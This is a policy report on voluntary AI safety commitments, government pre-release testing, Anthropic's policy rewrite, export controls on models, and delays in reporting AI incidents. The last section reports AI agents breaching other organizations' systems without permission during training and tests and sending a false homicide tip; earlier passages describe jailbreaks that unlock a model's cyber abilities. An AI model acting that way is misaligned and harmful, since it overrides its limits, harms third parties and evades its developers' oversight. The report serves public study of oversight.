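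This gives eight points out of a possible 48, or 17 percent, and eleven companies have none. These are the figures in the paper's abstract. The paper's tables give 23 percent and ten companies with none, because they include all three points for Palantir, credited automatically on the grounds that it does not seem to develop frontier models. The lower figure is the better summary, since those points do not reflect anything Palantir did. Various kinds of automatic credit make up half of Palantir's total score of 14 points.

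### What companies shared with the government

The indicators on information sharing bear most directly on federal oversight. All sixteen companies met the easiest one, joining a forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the AI Safety Institute, as the federal testing center was then called. Nine met the indicator for sharing information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the one for sharing information with the government.

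Wang and colleagues credited those two for their August 2024 agreements with the institute, which gave it access to new models before and after release. They counted only non-public information about risks, not government contracts, testimony to Congress or answers to investigators. Nvidia had contributed to a national research program and was working with a defense agency on detecting AI images, but it did not get the point. Neither did Palantir, which works extensively for the government.

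This is a strict test for a promise to "work toward" sharing, and some of the other fourteen companies may have briefed officials privately. But the two companies that passed did so because they signed a second, more specific agreement more than a year after the first. The White House pledge may have helped bring about those agreements. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed theirs only in May 2026, nearly three years after Google and Microsoft made the pledge.

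### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a promise. It does not prove that the company broke it. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything about their conduct, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored poorly. Anthropic, for example, received a zero on access to weights, although it would be surprising if all its employees could copy them. Adobe had said that it red-teams its image generator, but it received a zero for internal red-teaming because it had not made clear which risks the tests cover.

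At least one company had published enough to pass each of the three indicators on model weights, which suggests to Wang and colleagues that the others could say more without helping thieves, although companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Eight companies scored zero on bounties because they had no public program that qualified. Secrecy is an even weaker excuse there, since a bounty works only if people know about it.

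A point can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did something else that worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. The points also depend on the companies' own descriptions of what they do. OpenAI's score of 83 percent is therefore not the share of its promises that it kept, because it may have done more than it published or done some things less well than it described.

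The study cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did. The researchers would need to know how the companies behaved before signing, or how similar companies that did not sign behaved over the same period. They searched for actions taken since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn a point for something it did months before it signed. All sixteen companies earned a pass for reporting what their models can do, but they would surely have reported this anyway because it helps sell the models.

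The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight from September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Most companies in that group build frontier models, while several in the second mainly sell other software or hardware. The first group's extra time seems a less likely explanation, since the second group also had more than 15 months before the cutoff.

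### Three recommendations

Wang and colleagues recommend, first, that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. The vaguest promise in the 2023 text is to "commit generally" to goals such as advancing privacy and protecting children. Blocking abusive images and keeping young children off a chatbot both protect children, but in quite different ways.

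The second recommendation is to fit commitments to each company or its role in the industry. Asking companies that mostly do not develop models to guard model weights made little sense. The White House did better in 2024, when a separate set of pledges against sexual images made without consent gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different platforms.

The third is to let the public check. Six months after signing, companies could publish a report that explains what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it. This would address the study's biggest gap, although outsiders would still need some way to verify the reports. Wang and colleagues already dispute some companies' claims. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues answered that publishing information does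 not count as sharing non-public information. They prefer Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each of its commitments next to the actions it has taken.

These changes would cost companies little and make broken promises easier to spot, but they would not add any penalty. The White House accord of September 2026 does not follow the third recommendation, because it lets companies keep their audits private.

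### The Seoul commitments

At an international summit in Bletchley, England, in November 2023, before the one in Seoul, four major developers agreed to open their models to pre-release testing. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to.

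In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, made more detailed promises to the British and South Korean governments. The full text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents. The United States did not receive the pledge, but the companies agreed that if they could not publish certain details, they would share them with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". They also reaffirmed a list of practices that closely follows the eight White House commitments.

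The new promise was to decide in advance when to stop developing or deploying a model. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The company would also explain how it planned to reduce those risks and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If it could not bring the risks back below the threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

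The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such rules "if-then commitments". If a model reaches a certain capability level, the company must respond in a way it chose beforehand. Suppose Tern sets its threshold at the ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If tests show that a new model can do this, Tern must add filters and tighten its security. If a skilled tester can still get the instructions out of the model, Tern must not release it.

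Companies' frameworks use different scales. Microsoft rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and requires further review and safeguards for the top two. Amazon sets thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for offensive cyber operations and for automated AI research.

The promise not to deploy is stronger than anything in the White House text, but each company sets its own thresholds and can test its own models and judge its own safeguards. Governments may help define the thresholds, again "as appropriate". The signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly. This clause applies to all eight paragraphs of the commitments, including the promise not to deploy. A company that withdrew that promise and published its reasons could therefore argue that it was still following the Seoul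 text.

### How many companies published a framework

Four more companies joined after the summit, for a total of twenty. Twelve have published a safety framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives the same count for December 2025 and says that the other eight failed to honor their commitment.

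Two of the eight, IBM and Samsung, did publish something, though not what they had promised in Seoul. IBM summarized its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other six signatories as having no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

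All five leading American developers published a framework. Nvidia published its framework late, since METR still listed the company as missing one in March 2025, after the deadline. Inflection and IBM are the only American signatories without one.

The evidence that a pledge changed behavior is stronger here than in the White House case. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline. New laws in Europe and California also gave companies a reason to write one that year, so the pledge may not be the only cause. But a specific document with a due date was easier to demand than "work toward information sharing", and 12 of 20 companies delivered it.

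### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company could meet the deadline with a weak framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks on behalf of SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

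Anthropic's scores of 80 percent from Wang and colleagues and 34 percent from Stelling and colleagues are compatible because they measure different things. Wang's team looked for evidence that a company had done what it promised, while Stelling's team judged how much it had promised. A company that promises little and does it can score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Much of the problem is the discretion companies keep for themselves. Most say they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. No company scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. On the risk of people losing control of an AI system, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards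 they had ready. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

The standard may be too high. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, one of the researchers who did the scoring, was also the lead author of the paper the standard comes from. The scores cover only what the companies wrote down, so a careful company with a brief framework would score badly.

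The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, triple the median company's score. That score is a more useful comparison, because at least one frontier company has already accepted each of those practices.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification when they revised their frameworks. Unless a company lists and explains its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. Several companies measure risk relative to what their competitors do, so if one lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own rules.

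### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which does not include that commitment.

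The old policy had worked at least once. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for ASL-3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons. As a precaution, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards, which filtered dangerous requests and tightened security for the model's weights. When it announced the new version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the old one had led it to build those safeguards and that their cost was reasonable.

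One of Anthropic's three reasons for the change was that its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.

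The second reason was that the federal government had turned its attention to competition and growth, whereas Anthropic had hoped governments would act as the dangers became clearer. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

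Anthropic argued that defining the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them would have violated the spirit of the policy, and that it was more honest to admit the problem before reaching those levels. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but it says the goals are not "hard commitments". It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and promises outside review of the reports in certain circumstances. When it announced Version 3.0, none of its models required that review.

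Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

METR's policy director was more critical, Zhang and colleagues report. He saw the change as further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments should write such frameworks into law.

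If Anthropic had promised only to follow whatever policy was in force, it did not break its promise, because it changed the policy openly and gave its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. But people valued the 2023 policy because it said the company would stop when stopping would be expensive. Anthropic withdrew that commitment as its models were approaching some of the thresholds, before it could lose any money by pausing. Although Anthropic kept to the letter of its policy, anyone who had relied on the pause as a safeguard no longer had one.

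Anthropic's reasons may still be good. If it had paused alone, less careful competitors could have taken the lead, and the public might have been no safer. But the same argument applies to every developer that makes such a promise alone, so it also gives governments a reason not to rely on these promises. When a company can revise its pledge, the public learns what the company currently plans and is owed an explanation if the plan changes, but has no guarantee that the company will stop.

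The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from that year. Anthropic offers marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which removed the pause.

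## Access agreements: letting the government test models before release

OpenAI and Anthropic signed access agreements with the federal testing center in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. In June President Trump ordered officials to design a wider scheme for early access. But that month the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold one back, which raises the question of how voluntary the testing still is.

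### How an evaluation works

The developer and the center first sign an agreement, which can cover a series of models. When a new model is nearly ready, the developer gives the center's staff access to it. The center can also assess models after release and research AI capabilities and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, which summarizes the May 2026 agreements.

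The developer may give testers a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Suppose a developer has trained its model to refuse requests to break into a hospital's network. Testers who have only the public version learn that the model refuses, but not whether it could break in if someone got around the refusal. With the safeguards off, they can measure that ability directly.

The testers also need the protected version, to check how well its safeguards work. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, while a narrow one works only for certain requests. It is therefore hard to judge how serious a reported jailbreak is without knowing which kind it was.

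The center's staff run the unclassified tests, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The June order requires other agencies to maintain a separate, classified test of cyber abilities. Several outside groups may examine the same model. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organizations together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards.

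When testing ends, the center gives the developer its feedback. The developer can then strengthen the safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead without changes. It may describe some of the results in a system card, a document that developers publish with a new model to explain how they tested it. The developer writes the card, so it chooses which outside findings to mention.

### Agreements with five developers

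The center has since renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. That description leaves unclear whether the two companies now owe the center more access or less. The center signed the three newer agreements on May 5, 2026. Chris Fall, who had just become its director, said they would help the center expand its work "at a critical moment". The five companies with agreements did not include Meta.

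The public knows who signed the agreements, when, and for what general purpose, and that developers may hand over models with weakened safeguards. Public descriptions of the agreements don't specify how many days the center has to test a model, whether a developer may withhold one, or whether the developer must respond to the findings. Those terms largely determine how useful a test can be.

The Commerce Department removed the announcement of the May agreements from its website that same month without explanation, according to Transformer. People familiar with the matter later said that White House officials had told the center to take it down while they finished the executive order. The agreements seem to have remained in effect, since two people who know the center's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

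The center's total of more than 40 evaluations by May suggests that testing is routine there. But the total doesn't measure how thorough the tests were, because a two-day check counts as much as a two-month study. It also doesn't show how often developers changed a model because of what the center found.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and gave it only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about it. The White House then drafted an order on early access to such models. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but canceled the event, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order* that Trump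 signed a revised version without a ceremony on June 2.

The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days. It also adds the commerce secretary, whose department includes the testing center, to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

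Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register prints in full, gave the lead agencies 60 days to produce two things, one of which was the classified test of cyber abilities that the NSA director uses to identify covered frontier models. The agencies could share these assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn how its model was assessed even though the public could not.

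The other was a voluntary framework, which the agencies were to design with AI developers. It would let a developer do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
3. work with the government to choose trusted partners that get the model early, so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

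The order's 30-day window comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". The public may have to wait longer, because the order does not limit how long the model can stay with those partners. If Tern gave the government a model on June 1, its trusted partners might receive it on July 1 and the public in August or September. O'Brien instead describes the window as a review of up to a month before public release.

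The government's access is also subject to rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Developers have good reason to want these rules, because someone who copied a model could steal years of work. But nondisclosure rules could also keep the public from learning the test results.

Under another clause, nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads the order as encouraging early access without requiring it. A White House official went further in July and said that the order bars mandatory licensing, but the text only stops officials from using section 3 as the basis for a license. It does not affect any powers they have under other laws, such as those on exports. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court,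 so a developer that felt the framework had become compulsory could not sue under the order alone.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, liked that it was voluntary but worried about giving the NSA director so much discretion. He told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" the policy against a company it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Ten days later, the government acted against Anthropic using a different power.

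### The framework that officials finished in August

An unnamed White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete by its August 1 deadline, but would not describe its contents. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), quoting Axios, reports that the official acknowledged the framework was not classified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it.

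Officials briefed the industry on August 4. Unnamed people told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). If they are right, officials designed the framework largely without the developers, although the order directed officials to work with them on it. Semafor also reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. In that case, it may have changed little for companies that had agreements with the center. Companies that officials did not brief would have to decide whether to join without being able to read the framework.

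Accounts of the scope are brief. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a test of hacking ability, which is consistent with the order. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) adds that the framework covers certain models whose code developers do not release. If so, a developer that lets anyone download its model might fall outside the scheme, even though nobody can recall a model after people have copied it. But Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing for the framework's text, has not seen it either, so its account is uncertain.

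CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Altman told a reporter. He called the review "productive". If another developer says nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it took part in a review or skipped it.

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 and sued them under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1. It wants the framework's text and terms, the list of participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified test. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to produce key documents, according to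 The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the exact questions on a cyber test were public, developers could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review, and attackers could learn which abilities the government worries about most. Publishing a list of participating companies or a rule about how long a review takes carries neither risk.

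### The halt in publication

Until June 2026, the center published some of its assessments, which other researchers could use. Then administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing them while they put the executive order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, attributes this account to unnamed people. The center could still test models internally and work with other agencies.

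The same people described a dispute over who should control testing. Cairncross and Bessent had pushed for national security to play a bigger part in it. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. OpenAI and other companies told the administration that the center should keep its powers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow companies down no matter who ran it.

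Officials presented the halt as temporary, but it outlasted the work on the framework. Members of Congress began asking about it in August, and in November the Associated Press reported that the center was still not publishing its research. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

Publication mattered because nobody has to act on the center's findings. If the center published a warning, customers, reporters and legislators could at least ask the developer about it, the kind of pressure OpenAI's June blueprint relies on. Without publication, the center depends on the developer's goodwill and senior officials' interest, and both can fade when a release is worth billions of dollars.

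The center could publish less and still be useful. It could issue a short notice with the dates of a test, the risks covered, whether the safeguards were off and whether the developer had responded, none of which would help an attacker.

### What the system cards credit

System cards give some evidence of what government testers find. Transformer compared the credits in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both cards list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American center. The British institute has far more money and staff, and Transformer concludes that it has made better use of its access, routinely finding weaknesses that other agencies miss.

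The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two cards. The center may have found problems that the developers fixed quietly or that officials wanted to keep secret. It may also have spent its time measuring dangerous abilities while the British looked for ways around the safeguards. A developer may also see an advantage in showing that a respected foreign institute examined its product.

Altman's comments support the view that the American testers contributed more than the cards show. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, he said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This is some of the best public evidence that access leads to safer models. But Altman did not describe the changes,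 and he had good reason to compliment officials who had just asked him to delay a product. A published assessment would have let outsiders check his account.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had done more or less what supporters of voluntary testing ask. In the weeks before the launch, it let the US government, the British institute and private testers test Fable 5, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Fable 5, which was less powerful than Mythos 5, was available to the public with safeguards that limited its help with cyberattacks.

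At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. It had ninety minutes to do so, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

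The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies testing the release found a workaround in Fable 5 that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government gave the company only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to the statement, the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too.

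The disagreement is partly about a real technical difficulty. Programmers ask AI models to find and fix flaws every day, and a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. An attacker could send the same request and use the answer to break in. Blocking all such requests would take a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems, but allowing them will help some attackers. Anthropic accepted that it could not make its safeguards perfect. It tried to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to find, and to watch for attacks so that it could shut them down.

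Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the government has not published the letter or its evidence. The center seems to have run a test days earlier, but it had stopped publishing by then. Early access did not prevent the crisis, whichever side was right. The government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people over a trivial flaw if Anthropic was right, and the tests before launch had missed a serious flaw if the administration was right.

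The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the government most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license for a particular activity, and the department has often done so to stop sales of computer chips to certain Chinese buyers. Just Security called the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere. If this reading is correct, the administration imposed a license requirement on two AI models ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any such requirement.

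Fall then held technical meetings with Anthropic, but Transformer reports that it was Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access. Mythos 5 returned first, for a limited group of trusted partners whose names the government has not released. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic agreed to cooperate further with the government, DW reports. The company also added safeguards that send some cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

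### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were under export controls, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on an unnamed source, called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The framework did not exist yet, so the officials had no published procedure to follow.

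On June 26, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had limited the preview at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. If that approval was required, officials could keep a company from getting the model, rather than just learning which companies OpenAI had chosen.

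The center then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official objected to the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

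The thirteen-day delay was short, and staged releases are not unusual. Anthropic, for example, had limited Mythos to selected partners in April. The wait did not seem to damage OpenAI's business much, since it still launched within the few weeks it had originally announced. Still, Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* quotes the company as saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

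### Can a developer refuse?

OpenAI could legally have refused the request, since no statute required it to wait, and the public record contains no threat. But the request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had taken its main rival's best models off the market in an evening, which OpenAI knew without officials having to mention it. Altman told his staff that a limited preview was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible, according to a person who spoke to The Information. He seems to have thought that refusing would delay the release more than agreeing would.

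People often make voluntary agreements with a government that could compel them. An American company that finds a fault in its toasters will usually recall them before the safety regulator goes to court. The company still has a meaningful choice, because it knows the rules, can guess what the regulator would do, and can argue its side before a judge. Frontier developers had few of these advantages in June, when the government had not published its criteria for restricting a model or the steps a company could take to lift a restriction.

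Anthropic had cooperated with the government's testers and then lost access to its own market. A developer might conclude that giving the government early access offers no protection and that it gains little by cooperating, or that it should agree to whatever officials ask to stay on good terms with them. Either conclusion would be bad for testing, because the first would lead companies to share less and the second would make the results matter less than the relationship with officials.

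The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, during a dispute with the company, and Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling it out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that suspicion, because it suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, possibly because Fable 5 was already on sale when officials learned of the flaw. Without published reasons, the public can't rule out favoritism, and the administration can't easily disprove it.

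### For and against keeping access voluntary

Speed is the most obvious advantage of voluntary access. The center signed agreements with three large developers in May, while Congress still has not passed a law. Testers can also change their methods as models change, whereas a statute that listed particular tests might be out of date within a year.

Supporters also argue that developers are more candid with testers who cannot punish them. A company that hands over a model without its safeguards is showing the government the most dangerous version of its product. If the results could lead to a ban, its lawyers might advise it to supply only what the law required. OpenAI's engineers spent days in Washington explaining their model's weak points, and they might have been less willing to do so for a regulator with the power to block the model.

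This argument is reasonable, but it depends on keeping the testers separate from the people who can stop a release. The center cannot stop one, but its parent department can, and did in June. A developer that tells the center about a weakness now has to consider who else in the government will hear of it. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that the June order could also affect how companies plan their releases, if they fear that security officials will find a model risky and slow its release.

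Critics object first that a voluntary system covers only the companies that join. The developers with agreements already employ large safety teams and face a lot of public attention. A company that was careless, or desperate to catch up with its rivals, would have more to hide and could stay away. The public might not find out, because participation in the August framework is confidential.

Secrecy also affects people who never deal with the government. Trusted partners can use a powerful model before their competitors, and Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that independent and open-source developers have no apparent way to become partners. It adds that Congress cannot properly oversee a program whose terms it has not seen, and that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. Protect Democracy is a party to a lawsuit and uses harsh language, calling the scheme a "secret de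 facto regulatory regime". But the government could answer most of these complaints by publishing the unclassified text.

In June, officials already had enough power to remove a model from the market within hours, which weakens opponents' objection that mandatory review would give them too much power over new technology. A law could require officials to give reasons, meet deadlines and allow appeals. Anthropic asked for roughly this on the day it lost its models, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security argued that unless the administration considers broader safety rules for AI, it may have only another private letter to use against the next dangerous model.

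## Telling governments when something goes wrong

The government learns little from pre-release testing about how a model behaves during development. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other organizations' systems without permission during training and tests. All four companies had promised the White House in 2023 to work toward sharing information about risks with governments. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no federal law clearly requires a developer to report such an incident. These cases therefore show how the companies behave when reporting is largely up to them.

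A report can be late because the developer took weeks to notice what its agents had done, or because it noticed quickly and then waited. Telling these apart requires four dates: when the incident happened, and when the developer, the affected organization and the public each learned of it.

### What happened when

| Incident | Happened | Developer learned | Affected party heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
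| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Knew by July 16 | July 16 (attack); later in July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August | September 10 | Late September |
| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | – | – | July 30 |
| Google: three companies | May | – | – | September |
| Anthropic: US visa forms | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
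| Anthropic: Philadelphia police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

A dash marks a date missing from the accounts cited below.

Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems on July 16. According to its technical report, OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible.

On June 18, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and emailed a publicly available government address about it on September 10, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. OpenAI said the model had not accessed any personal health records.

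Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The public learned of the earliest breach three to four months after it happened. In early August, Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that Meta had become the third large developer to disclose a breach during safety testing, after Anthropic and OpenAI.

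Google's Gemini model breached three companies in May during an outside laboratory's test. Google confirmed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Fischer and Presta write that the company waited nearly two months to tell the public. If that period began when Google learned of the breaches, Google found out in July or early August, at least a month after they happened.

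In both incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October, a model did something in the real world that its developer had not wanted, and the developer did not notice for weeks. One model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website, and the department processed none of them. Another sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a website whose filter marked the tip as spam. Neither incident was a break-in, because the models used forms that anyone can fill in.

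### Late to notice and late to report

The Philadelphia case has the most complete dates, which the police gave to reporters, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days after its model sent the tip. The company took 72 days to find out about the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

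OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened, almost the same total as Anthropic's. OpenAI learned of the breach sometime in August, so it took between 44 and 74 days to notice it and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. Fischer and Presta put the delay in telling the government at a month. OpenAI was therefore probably much slower than Anthropic to report what it knew.

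Anthropic discovered the visa applications in late September, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish account of reporting by Axios. One application dated from May and had gone unnoticed for about four months. Anthropic told the State Department within roughly two weeks of the discovery.

A reporting deadline would shorten only part of the delay. If a law had required developers to report within three days of discovery, Philadelphia would have heard six days sooner and Australia one to five weeks sooner, but the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the tip would have stayed the same. Such a law might even reward a company for not looking, because the deadline applies only once the company has found something. To shorten the first delay, a developer has to monitor its agents as they work or search its records afterwards.

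Both companies searched more thoroughly after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing its training incidents in response to that attack. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts. If Hugging Face had missed the attack or kept quiet about it, the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden for longer.

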